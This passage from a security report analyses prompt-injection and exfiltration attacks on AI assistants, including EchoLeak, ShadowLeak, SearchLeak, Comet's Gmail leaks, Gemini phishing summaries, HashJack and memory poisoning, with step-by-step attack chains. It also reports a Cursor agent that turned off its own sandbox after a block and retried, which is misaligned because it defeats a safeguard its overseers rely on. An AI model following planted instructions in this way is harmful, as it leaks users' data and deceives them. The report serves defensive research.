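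Some coverage called the attack "zero-click". Blanco notes that the developer must still ask Claude to open the file, and that the term here means only that the app didn't require a second confirmation.

Claude did nothing wrong in reading the file, because its user had asked it to. The script targeted the browser engine inside the app and would have worked even if Claude had recognised the file as hostile and said so, provided the pane had already displayed the file. Noma's work was again a demonstration, and Blanco found no report of real victims.

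### Three browser rules in five coding tools

The preview pane is one example of a wider trend. Several coding tools now contain a small browser, so that the assistant can show the developer a page it has built or look something up. In October 2026 Forever Security published a study of five of them, which it called EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* gives the three rules that Forever tested. All standalone browsers follow them:

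- a web page cannot run commands on the user's computer;
- a local file cannot read the user's other files;
- only the browser itself writes the address in the address bar.

Each vendor had loosened the restrictions in its built-in browser somewhat so that the assistant could preview a project or read a tab's contents, and in each product one of those restrictions was no longer enforced.

| Product | Vendor | Rule that failed | Result in Forever's test | State on 29 October 2026 |
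|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Cursor | Pages cannot run commands | A web page got the agent to start a program | Repaired |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | Only the browser writes the address | A false address appeared above a fake sign-in form | Repaired |
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic | Local files cannot read other files | A local page read files across the disk | Repaired |
| VS Code | Microsoft | Local files cannot read other files | A local page read files across the disk | Not repaired |
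| Codex | OpenAI | Local files cannot read other files | A local page read files across the disk | Not repaired |

**Cursor** is the exception in this group because the attack needed the model's cooperation. Forever's page showed the developer a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked for permission to run it, which the developer could give by pressing Enter once. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what such commands can access, blocked this one. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so.

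The test only opened the Calculator, but an attacker could have run any program with the developer's full rights. Forever says that the attack depends on which model is in use and doesn't always succeed. Weizman told Help Net Security that organisations should assume agents may try to get around their own safeguards, and that his team had seen this in other research. His impression comes from a series of tests and doesn't show how often this happens.

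The more certain lesson is that a sandbox the agent can turn off is not a hard boundary, because a hard boundary has to hold whatever the model does. Such a sandbox probably prevents many accidents in ordinary use, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can influence the agent's actions.

**GitHub Copilot** is a coding assistant, separate from the Copilot in Edge. Its built-in browser let a page report its own address, and the app checked only that the reported text looked like a web address. Forever's page gave the address of GitHub's login page and showed a fake sign-in form. A user who checked the address bar before typing a password would have seen GitHub's address.

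The false address also appeared in the agent's list of open tabs. This could be the worse consequence in the long run, because several proposed defences, including the Trail of Bits plan to extend the same-origin policy to assistants, depend on correctly identifying which site each piece of text came from. If a page can falsify its address, such a defence would apply the wrong rules without any sign of the error.

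In **Claude Desktop, VS Code and Codex**, an HTML file on the disk could read far beyond its own project. In a standalone browser, such a file can do little more than display itself. The attack began with a project that looked like a routine financial report. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, the assistant offered a link to one of the project's files, and the developer clicked it. On Forever's machine, the opened file collected server keys, npm tokens and files containing passwords and other settings, then sent them out without showing anything on the screen.

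VS Code and Codex had no fix for this as of 29 October. Developers who use either should be wary of opening HTML files from unfamiliar projects, and Weizman advises teams to check the HTML files in every project they have marked as trusted. Microsoft and Anthropic had declined Forever's reports because the tools ask users whether they trust a project before opening it.

### One hole in Claude, found twice

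SneakPeek and EMBRACE both cover Claude Desktop, since Claude Code Desktop is part of that app. A reader could easily count one flaw as two.

Only Noma's findings include the size limit that let scripts run. They overlap with Forever's starting with Anthropic's first attempted fix, which blocked the direct way of reading files. Cybernews reports that Noma then got around the fix with a web worker, a background script that a page can start. Help Net Security describes Forever's finding in Claude in nearly the same terms, reporting that the app restricted a local page to its project folder but that the restriction did not apply to a web worker the page started.

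The dates fit too. According to Help Net Security, Forever reported its finding on 23 July and Noma filed a report on 24 July, which Anthropic accepted. Noma had sent its original report on 4 July, so the later one was most likely about the web worker, which would mean the two teams reported the same hole a day apart.

Sources disagree on the date of Anthropic's first repair. Cybersecurity360 gives 24 July, which would mean that Forever found a way around the repair a day before it came out. Blanco, citing the news site Dark Reading and Noma's press release, gives 9 July. The earlier date fits the other reports better, since it gives both teams two weeks to find the gap. Anthropic's final repair, on 17 August, closed the web worker route, and Help Net Security does not list Claude among the products still vulnerable in October.

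Together, the two studies are evidence of two faults in Claude Desktop, the missing protection for large files and the incomplete first repair. Two companies found the second fault separately, so there is little reason to doubt it. That both found it also suggests that it was not very hard to find, so a criminal examining the app that July might have found it too.

### Rights that belong to the component

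In each of these cases, a vendor gave extra rights to a component that normally displays other people's content, to make the assistant more useful. Google gave a web page access to files and the camera. Anthropic's pane opened strangers' files in a way that let those files read the disk. The coding tool vendors relaxed browser rules so that an assistant could see its own work.

The software then gave those rights to the component and did not check closely enough whose code was running inside it. Forever's results across the five browser assistants fit this explanation well. The same kind of extension gained access to files and the camera through Chrome's panel, control of the agent in Edge, and nearly everything in Comet, where Perplexity had given the agent the broadest powers. The attacker's skill was the same each time, so the differences probably come from which rights each vendor gave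 its component and how well it protected that component.

A vendor can respond by guarding the component better or by giving it fewer rights. Better guarding works, and for these faults users lose little from it. For example, small HTML files in Claude's pane never ran scripts, so the change only extends that rule to large ones. But a guard has to cover every route to the same file. Comet's block on file:// addresses failed when researchers wrote the address in another form, and Anthropic's first repair failed when the request came from a background script.

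Anthropic limited the access it gave Claude Code's expanded built-in browser, which can open, read and click on external sites. The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser that lets the AI read* reports that the browser starts from a clean profile with no saved logins, and that organisations can restrict it to a list of approved sites. Because the browser isn't logged in to the user's email, a page that takes it over can't open the mailbox, but Claude can't manage the mailbox for the user either. Anthropic directs people who want that to its Chrome extension.

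That extension is one of the five that Forever hijacked, and it has more than seven million downloads, according to aicentral in *open sesame*. Links between such products can also pass rights from one to the next. In *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw that could let attackers execute*, Lyons reports another flaw, which lets a browser extension get Claude Desktop to run code on the user's computer. Lyons writes that Anthropic has known about the flaw since May and has not repaired it.

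## Case reports: mail, documents and chats leaked from signed-in accounts

Mail, shared documents and chat histories are usually stored in online accounts rather than on the user's disk. An assistant can reach them wherever the user is signed in, so an attacker doesn't need access to local files to steal them. In several of the cases below, the attacker needed only a comment box or the victim's email address.

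### From a Reddit comment to the mailbox

Brave's August 2025 report on Comet describes a demonstration by Chaikin and Sahib in which a user opened a public Reddit post and clicked the button that summarises the current page. One comment contained planted instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet read the comment with the rest of the page, without any further action from the user.

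Comet took the user's email address from their Perplexity account page. It then used the email address to start a new login, slightly altering Perplexity's web address to get around the existing one. Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code, which Comet could read because the user was already signed in to Gmail. Comet posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read the reply in time could take over the user's Perplexity account.

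The hardest part of this attack to block is the step that sends the data out. In the calendar attack, Comet sent the stolen data to a server that the researchers controlled, and a list of approved sites could have stopped it. Here the data went to Reddit, in a reply on the page the user had asked the assistant to summarise, so even a rule that let the assistant write only to that page would have allowed it. The browser would have needed a rule based on where the data came from, so that text from Gmail could not go to Reddit.

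Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers treat page text as untrusted, check each action against the user's request, and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. They also recommend that browsers ask the user to confirm sensitive steps, such as sending an email. That last measure fits this case best, because the browser would have asked the user before sending the reply, when nothing had yet been lost. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib, writing as Kaul Sahib, later said that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in Atlas.

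Brave published more cases in October 2025, including one in which an agent again opened Gmail to look for a recent email. Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, commented that Brave's post did not make clear whether the vendors had fixed the flaws. He was already "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category (Willison, 2025).

### Five ways into the same mailbox

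Trail of Bits extracted mail from Comet in April 2025, three months before Brave did, during the audit that Perplexity commissioned. It published the results in February 2026. The audit's threat model had two main zones, compared with four in the map Trail of Bits later drew for agentic browsers in general. One was the user's computer, with the browser profile, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The auditors listed the tools that moved data between the two, such as those for fetching a web address, controlling the browser and searching the history, then looked for ways a stranger's text could trigger them.

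They found four techniques that worked. A page could give the assistant directions for summarising it, present the data theft as a security measure, imitate a system message, or imitate a message from the user. They used these techniques to build five attacks. In each, the user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and Comet sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

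In four of the five, Comet reached Gmail through a redirect. One page, for example, claimed to consist of three fragments that the assistant had to fetch and join. The first fragment's address was on the attacker's site, which redirected Comet to Gmail. Because the user was signed in, Comet received the mailbox as the first fragment. It then put the text of the fragments into a web address on the attacker's site, supposedly to join them, and opened it.

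Checking the address the assistant requested would not have caught this, because that address belonged to the page's own site. The software would have had to check where the browser ended up. Perplexity's later block on file:// addresses had a similar weakness.

The fifth attack had two stages. The first page contained a fake message from the user, which apologised for choosing the wrong page, sent the assistant to another one and authorised it to share personal information there. The second page contained the request for the mail. Even if the model had been trained to treat requests for private data as suspicious, its context would already have contained what looked like the user's permission.

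Trail of Bits reports which attacks worked but not how often each one did. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the same post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's finding in July of that year is hard to reconcile with that claim. Perplexity may have blocked the specific attacks the auditors showed it but still let the agent read a stranger's page and the user's mailbox in the same task, which those attacks all relied on.

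### EchoLeak: an answer that sends data out

Comet had to open pages and submit text to leak anything, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leaked data by writing an answer.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching the user's mail, chats and files for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the model's context. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add material to what Copilot searches by sending an email. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an attacker could use such an email to steal company data. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation", which SiliconANGLE (2025) explains as manipulating a model into leaking information from beyond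 its intended context.

The attack, which has the identifier CVE-2025-32711, went as follows:

1. The attacker sent an email containing planted instructions. Microsoft has a classifier to detect such text, and, according to Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, the email got past it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material. The attacker could improve the odds of this by packing emails with text likely to match a search. CyberInsider reports that Aim Labs called this "RAG spraying".
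3. The email was now in the same context as the employee's private material. The model followed the planted instructions, picked out private data and wrote it into a web address in its answer.
4. Copilot normally strips external links from its answers. Its filter missed links in one of the styles that Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, allows.
5. The address was written as the address of an image. Browsers fetch images automatically when they display a page, so the employee did not have to click on anything.
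6. Copilot's content security policy allowed images only from approved sites. The researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams address through which the data could still reach them.

The attack is "zero-click" because the employee never has to open the email. The model's mistake was in the third step. In the last three steps, ordinary code should have stopped the data from leaving regardless of what the model wrote, but each safeguard had a gap. An assistant that can't click, type or browse can still leak data if the software that displays its answers loads images from outside.

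Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers that used the flaw.

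Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognised a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. It is a shorter version of Trail of Bits' map of crossings, without the attacks that change a user's data. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, write that practitioners now assume an agent with all three cannot be made safe through the model's behaviour. If that assumption is right, a vendor has to remove at least one of the three.

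ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT, targeted Deep Research, a feature that searches many sources on its own, when the user had connected it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email with visually hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive mail and visit a web address with that information in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the research service, not the user's browser. An employer monitoring its own computers might therefore see no trace of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

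### SearchLeak: the same assistant a year later

In June 2026, Varonis, a data security software company, disclosed another way to get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. This attack did require the user to click a link to Microsoft's own site.

The link contained a search query. Many search engines accept such links, and they are harmless in an ordinary one, but Copilot treated the query as a request and carried it out as soon as the page opened. Without the victim typing anything, Copilot searched the mailbox for an email and wrote its subject line into the address of an image.

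To guard against dangerous formatting, Microsoft's software marked each Copilot answer as plain text once it was complete, so that the browser would not load anything in it. But the browser displays the answer while the model is still writing, so it requested the image before the protection took effect. The content security policy limited the request to approved sites, but Bing was one of them. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address in the request, so Bing's server contacted the attacker's server and passed on the subject line.

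The published demonstration took only the subject line of one email, but that can be enough to do damage because some services put one-time codes there. Varonis also lists salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes as being at risk, since Copilot can access whatever the employee can open.

Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical, although its numerical scores were lower than that rating suggests. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) lists a 6.5 from Microsoft and a 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a 9.3, and part of the difference is probably that this attack required a click.

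Microsoft had seen similar ways of getting instructions into Copilot and data out of it before. Varonis had already used a link to give instructions to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt, and its researchers were surprised that the same method worked on the business product. The data left much as it had in EchoLeak, but through Bing instead of Teams. Whatever Microsoft changed in May 2025 did not stop Copilot's pages from sending data to an approved service that would pass it on.

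The first step of the attack looks easy to prevent. If the link had only filled in the search box and left the user to press Enter, Copilot would not have acted on a stranger's request by itself, and users would have faced little inconvenience. Varonis recommends sanitizing the answer as the browser displays it, and treating every approved site that fetches URLs on request as a possible route for leaking data.

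### Confidential mail that Copilot should have skipped

Private data can also reach a model without an attacker. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with labelled material. With the right policy, Copilot should leave those emails out of its answers.

From January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails labelled confidential, despite the label. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January and began to deploy a fix in early February. The fault affected the chat's "work tab" and mail in the Drafts and Sent Items folders. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft said that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing these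 emails. Microsoft attributed this to a code error.

The Copilot bug involved no planted instructions and opened no route for data to reach an outsider. Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The notice about the bug also appeared on a support site for the National Health Service in England. According to TahawulTech, citing the BBC, the NHS said that the emails' contents stayed with the people who wrote them and that no patient information was exposed.

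Copilot showed each user only their own mailbox, so Microsoft's account of access is convincing. The company's claim that its "data protection policies remained intact" is less convincing, because customers had set a policy to keep labelled mail away from Copilot, and for some weeks Copilot failed to apply it. Microsoft also described the mail as written by the user, but a sent reply often quotes the message it answers, so TechRadar presumes that Copilot had access to whole threads, including other people's messages.

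The fault would have mattered more if combined with an attack like EchoLeak. A company that excludes its most sensitive mail from Copilot limits what an attacker can steal with planted instructions. While the exclusion wasn't working, an attacker who got instructions into the work tab might have reached that mail too, though no source reports that anyone did.

### A shared chat that opened the private ones

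ChatGPT lets users publish a conversation and send others the link. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Parameter found that a malicious shared link could expose the private chats of anyone who opened it while signed in. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) explains how two harmless features of a conversation combined to make this possible.

One was Preview, which turns HTML in a chat into a small working web page. A Preview can contain anybody's code, so ChatGPT displays it in a restricted frame at a separate web address. The same-origin policy keeps that frame from reading the ChatGPT page around it, and the attack did not break this protection. But frames from different sites can still send each other messages, and the receiving page has to check who sent them.

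The other feature was an interactive graph. To draw it, ChatGPT loaded a mathematics library called MathLive into its main page. MathLive then listened for messages about its on-screen keyboard and accepted them from any sender. These messages could include HTML for the keyboard's layout. The researchers' Preview sent HTML that created a new frame. MathLive inserted the HTML into ChatGPT's main page, so the browser treated the frame as part of ChatGPT's own site.

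ChatGPT's content security policy still blocked scripts written into the page. But it allowed scripts from YouTube, and the researchers found a YouTube service that would return code they chose. That code ran with the victim's login. In the test, it listed the victim's conversations, opened one the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to the researchers' server. It could also have acted on the account as the victim.

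An early version of the attack required the victim to connect to an app that the researchers controlled. In the most stable version, the victim opened the link and clicked the Preview button once. The researchers then got the Preview to open by itself, and Goyal reports that it did so three times in a separate account, about four and a half seconds after the page opened. Parameter tested only its own accounts and, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), found no evidence of attacks on real users.

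OpenAI kept strangers' code at a separate web address, but a library it used for graphs let that code insert HTML into the page where the user was signed in. The theft did not require a model to follow the attacker's instructions. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called the $5,000 OpenAI paid for the report "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

OpenAI received the report on 18 October and had fixed the flaw by 26 October. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now rejects the messages the attack relied on. Removing YouTube from the approved list would have broken this attack, but a Preview could still have put HTML into the main page. MathLive changed its default on 31 October, so other sites that use the current version also get the sender check unless their developers choose otherwise.

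### What the repairs removed

For each case, the table lists the private data, the untrusted input, the route by which data could leave, and which of these the vendor is known to have removed.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted input | Exit | Removed by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Chaikin and Sahib | Email address and a one-time code from Gmail | Reddit comment | Reply on Reddit | Unclear; later tests found the repair incomplete |
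| Comet, Trail of Bits | Gmail messages | Attacker's web page | Request to the attacker's server | Unclear; Perplexity says it closed the gaps |
| EchoLeak | Company data within Copilot's reach | Outside email | Image request by way of Teams | Unclear |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail messages | Outside email | Web request from the research service | Unclear |
| SearchLeak | Subject line of an email, in the demonstration | Text in a link | Image request by way of Bing | Unclear |
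| Copilot and confidential mail | Labelled drafts and sent mail | None | None | Copilot's access to the labelled mail |
| ChatGPT shared link | Private chats | Code in a shared conversation | Request from the victim's browser | The input's route into the main page |

The answer is clear only in the two cases without planted instructions. In both, the vendor had a rule that its software was not enforcing. Enforcing it took nothing away from users, because Copilot was never meant to summarise the labelled mail and ChatGPT's graphs work without keyboard messages from a stranger's Preview.

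The other five are harder to repair in the same way, because a mail assistant needs to read both the user's private messages and messages from outsiders. Loading images from other sites, which can let data out, is easier to give up, at least for an office assistant, which can answer nearly any question without it. Microsoft had tried to prevent such leaks with its list of approved sites, but both attacks on Copilot sent data out through Microsoft services on that list.

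## Case reports: summaries altered to mislead the person reading them

An attacker who can't get data out of an assistant may still control what it tells the user, as the invented rival did with the guesthouse. The harm comes when the user mistakes the attacker's words for the assistant's and acts on them.

Planted text can make an assistant say something false, leave something out, or add a link or telephone number that leads to the attacker. It can also put an instruction into the assistant's memory, the notes that some products keep between conversations, and so affect later answers about other pages.

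A reader can spot a false statement or an omission in a summary by going back to the original page. Going back to a colleague's email doesn't expose a fake Google security warning in its summary in the same way, because nobody expects the email itself to contain Google's warnings.

### A Gmail warning that Google did not write

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw in the email summaries that Gemini writes for users of Google Workspace, Google's office software. An anonymous researcher had reported the flaw to 0din, Mozilla's bug bounty programme, which Figueroa manages.

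The attacker sent an email with ordinary visible text and a second passage that Gmail displayed as blank space, because the message's code styled it in white or at a font size of zero. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini received the code and followed the instructions in the hidden passage. It ended its summary with a warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised and gave a telephone number to call, which in a real attack would connect the user to a criminal.

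Gmail works out how each piece of text will look before displaying a message. The summary feature evidently didn't use that information, and nothing removed the invisible text before the email went to the model. The email contained no link or attachment for a spam filter to examine. A filter that scanned the message's code could have found the hidden passage, and Figueroa recommends that companies use one. He also suggests isolating any email that contains such text, but that would probably catch a lot of harmless mail, since newsletters often hide a line of preview text for the inbox to display. Removing the hidden text before it reaches the model would cause much less trouble.

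Figueroa says the attack worked partly because the hidden passage was disguised as an administrator's order, which Gemini gave a higher priority. This is plausible because Trail of Bits fooled Comet with imitation system messages. But he doesn't report testing the same passage without the disguise, so it's unclear how much the disguise helped. He also doesn't say how often the attack worked. A journalist at Startup Daily tried it independently and also got phishing links into a summary.

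Researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024, and Google had already published countermeasures when 0din showed that the technique still worked. Google replied that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using this attack on real victims (TechBriefly, 2025).

Google now describes a filter in an undated help page. When Gemini in Workspace detects content that may be malicious, it warns the user. It may also leave that content out of its answer or use none of the user's content. For example, if someone asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not answer.

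As a side effect, a stranger whose email sets off the filter could stop Gemini from summarising the messages around it. That would be a nuisance, but far better than a false warning. The bigger limitation is that the filter has to recognise the attack, and Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email.

Microsoft's email summaries had much the same problem as Google's. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes how text planted in an email could shape Copilot's summary. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* reports that the results depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's built-in summary button sometimes detected the instructions and refused. The button was less predictable with longer and more realistic emails, and some summaries included fragments of the planted text. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to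 repeat the planted text, usually after a normal-looking summary. An employee would have no reason to expect email summaries to be riskier in Teams than in Outlook.

### How far removing hidden text would help

Removing invisible text ensures that the model receives the same text the user sees, but developers first have to define "invisible". A zero font size is easy to detect, while white text on a white background is harder because the software has to compare the two colours.

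Trail of Bits suggests a different measure, which is to show the user the exact text that the model will receive and ask them to review it in the chat. This would expose hidden passages of any kind. The company concedes that people are unlikely to review a long document properly and may approve it blindly, which it calls "security theater". This concern seems justified, since most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the document.

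Attackers can sometimes leave their instructions in plain, visible text at the bottom of a long page, because a person who asks for a summary may never scroll that far.

### Links and images inside ChatGPT's answer

In May 2026, Permiso, which sells security software for AI agents, moved from email to web pages. Its *ChatGPhish* describes tests in which a user opened a page in Firefox and chose the menu option to summarise it with ChatGPT. One test page was the description of a project on GitHub, where programmers publish code. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary of the project, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to a site outside OpenAI's control.

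Permiso says this is not a Firefox bug. Firefox passed the page's text to ChatGPT, as the user had asked. Two things went wrong in ChatGPT. The model followed instructions from the page, and the interface displayed the resulting link like any other, with no sign that it had come from a stranger. The researchers repeated the test on their own web page about Kosovo to check that the effect did not depend on GitHub, and got the same result.

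ChatGPT also displayed images from addresses that the page supplied, and Permiso used this to put a QR code in the answer. A QR code is more dangerous than a link in one respect, because the victim scans it with a phone, which bypasses the protections on the computer. On the computer, the user can point at a link to see where it leads, the browser can block known phishing sites, and a password manager will detect that the address doesn't match the saved one.

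The images also leaked a little data. The victim's browser fetched them automatically, which gave the owner of the image's server the victim's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. Permiso says an attacker could use this to confirm that a chosen target had read a particular page through ChatGPT. EchoLeak also relied on an automatic image request, but there the model wrote private data into the image's address. Permiso's first report to OpenAI had "XSS" (cross-site scripting) and "Data Exfiltration" in its title. The finding is better understood as a phishing flaw that also allows some tracking, because the published tests don't show a script running in ChatGPT or the theft of a chat or file.

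Permiso's post also describes OpenAI's response. Permiso reported the flaw on 29 April through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for vendors. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the flaw from the details given. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May, which was labelled "Not Applicable" and then "duplicate", meaning that somebody had already reported the same issue. Xakep's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026) adds that Permiso's researcher, Andi Ahmeti, asked how his finding differed from the earlier one and got no answer, and that the flaw was still there when Permiso published on 29 May. If the report was a true duplicate, OpenAI had known about the problem before Permiso reported it.

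The display fault looks repairable in ordinary code. ChatGPT could mark links that came from the summarised page, show their full addresses, and stop loading images from sites it doesn't control. Users would lose some illustrations, but the tracking and the QR code would stop working, and the false link would look much less like a message from OpenAI. These changes wouldn't stop a model from writing a false sentence or a telephone number like the one in the Gemini case. A filter could remove all telephone numbers from summaries, but people sometimes ask for a summary to get the number.

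### Text in the web address

Gemini's false warning came from an email the attacker wrote, and ChatGPT's came from a page the attacker could edit. In November 2025, Cato Networks, a network security company, published an attack that works on pages the attacker can't change.

A web address may end with a # sign followed by text called a fragment, which usually marks the part of the page to jump to. The browser does not send the fragment to the website. Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, found that several browsers did pass it to their AI assistants, along with the rest of the address. An attacker could add instructions after the # in a link to a real bank's site. A customer who followed the link would see the bank's genuine page, but when they asked the assistant about it, the assistant would also receive the attacker's instructions.

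The bank could do very little about this. Its server never receives the fragment, so its logs show an ordinary visit, and its content security policy has nothing to block because the page is unaltered. The fragment doesn't reach security software that inspects network traffic either. Cato sells such software, and Simonovich says only that it can catch some later effects, such as a visit to a known phishing site.

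Simonovich tried six scenarios on demonstration sites, using Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome. Five of them needed only an altered answer:

- a false support number on a bank's page;
- invented news that a share price was about to rise;
- instructions that would weaken the security of a user's device or install malware;
- a changed dose on a page about a medicine;
- a link to a fake login page.

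All five worked to some degree in all three browsers. The sixth scenario, data theft, worked only in Comet, because its assistant could open the attacker's address in the background.

Edge and Chrome had safeguards that reduced the harm from links. Edge asked the user to confirm before it opened one, and Chrome often turned a link into a Google search for the same address. These safeguards don't protect against the changed medicine dose, because a person could read it in the summary and take the wrong amount without clicking on anything. In that scenario, the false text appeared in Edge and Chrome just as it did in Comet.

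The attack failed on Claude for Chrome and Atlas, but Simonovich doesn't explain why. Those products may not have given the model the fragment, which would block the attack however the model behaved. Or the model may have received the fragment and ignored it, in which case a differently worded one might still work.

Microsoft reported a fix on 27 October 2025, and Perplexity applied its final one on 18 November. Google's engineers reproduced the behaviour but classed it as intended, and it was still in Chrome when Simonovich published a week later. Google's position is hard to defend for a scenario like the changed dose. The browser could remove the fragment before passing the address to the assistant, which would work even if the model didn't recognise an attack. The assistant rarely needs the fragment, and removing it would at most hide which section of a long page the link pointed to.

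### A document about butterflies

In the cases so far, the false text appears in the summary, where a suspicious reader might notice it. Trail of Bits found a way to keep the planted text hidden until later. It tested several agentic browsers with a PDF and a gist, a short text published on GitHub. After reading one of these, the assistant claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended an invented company that could supposedly cut the cost of training AI a hundredfold.

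The gist was written as a company security policy, which instructed the assistant to answer from the company's own information wherever it could because outside sources were not fully reliable. It then presented the false account of the moon landing as part of that information. This gave the model a legitimate-sounding reason to prefer the gist to what it had learned in training.

The text also included an instruction for the assistant to say, if the user asked what the document was about, that it described species of butterflies. A user who wanted to check an unfamiliar document before relying on it would get this harmless description, while the false account stayed in the context and could influence later answers in the conversation.

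The company's proposed extension of the same-origin policy would not prevent the butterfly and Gagarin alterations, because it only restricts the requests an assistant may make. Users who read the preview of the model's input would see both.

Hardly anyone would believe the claim about Gagarin, and Trail of Bits probably chose it because an obvious falsehood makes a clear demonstration. The invented company is closer to what a dishonest seller would want. Trail of Bits does not say how many attempts it made.

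The butterfly summary is also the closest of these cases to an omission, because it left out everything in the gist. None of these researchers demonstrated a subtler omission, in which a summary is accurate but leaves out one fact, such as a safety recall on a product page. Readers would find that harder to notice than a false warning, because nothing in the answer would look strange.

### Instructions that outlast the page

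The false facts in the gist affected one conversation. Many assistants also save preferences and other details for future conversations, and an attacker who can write to that memory can influence those conversations without the user returning to the page.

The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that Microsoft's researchers found companies manipulating AI assistants for commercial gain through summary buttons on their own websites. The button's link opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in, which tells it to summarize the page and also to remember the site as a trusted source. In Microsoft's illustration, which used an invented productivity website, the assistant stored that site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

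The summary the user gets from the button may be accurate. The effect comes later, when the user asks about the same subject and the assistant draws on the stored preference. As in SearchLeak, the instruction arrives in a link, so a defence that treats page text as untrusted would not apply. Users can find the stored entry in the assistant's list of memories, but only if they think to look there. According to The Decoder, how well these requests work varies between assistants and has changed as vendors have improved their defences.

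Attackers can use planted memories to make an assistant favour a website, and can also combine them with data theft. Embrace The Red's talk *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* includes an attack of the second kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has patched the flaws from the talk, tracked as CVE-2026-24299. Asking the user before saving anything to memory would help against both kinds of attack, provided that the software, rather than the model, shows the question.

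### Mistakes that nobody planted

A language model can also get a summary wrong without outside interference, for example by misreading a table or confusing two people with similar names. These errors do harm too. Better training should make them rarer, but even a model that summarises very accurately may still follow a planted instruction. ChatGPT gave a genuine summary of the GitHub project, then immediately showed the false account notice.

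A researcher can tell an attack from a model's own mistake by removing the planted text and asking again. If the false statement disappears every time, the text caused it. Someone reading a single summary usually can't run this test. A link to an attacker's site is strong evidence of an attack by itself, because a model is very unlikely to invent a working phishing address. A wrong dose is weaker evidence, because the model could have misread the page. A patient harmed by it might never learn whether there was an attack unless the software kept a copy of what the model received.

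Figueroa suggests that vendors let users ask why a line is in a summary and trace it to its source. Tracing an ordinary error would lead the user to a passage that doesn't support the line, while tracing the Gemini warning would lead to white text telling Gemini to write it.

### Whether readers believe the summary

All of these attacks depend on a person trusting the answer, and the researchers mostly assume this trust. Ahmeti told eSecurity Planet, in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, that users have learned to distrust suspicious emails, but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". He said the planted text became much more convincing once it appeared in Copilot's window. Simonovich writes that HashJack is far more likely to succeed than traditional phishing because the victim is on a genuine site.

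Figueroa, Permiso, Simonovich and Trail of Bits may well be right, but they report no experiment on readers. They showed that the false text appeared on the screen, but did not measure how many people would call the number, scan the code or change their dose. Their work therefore can't show that altered summaries deceive more people than ordinary phishing emails do.

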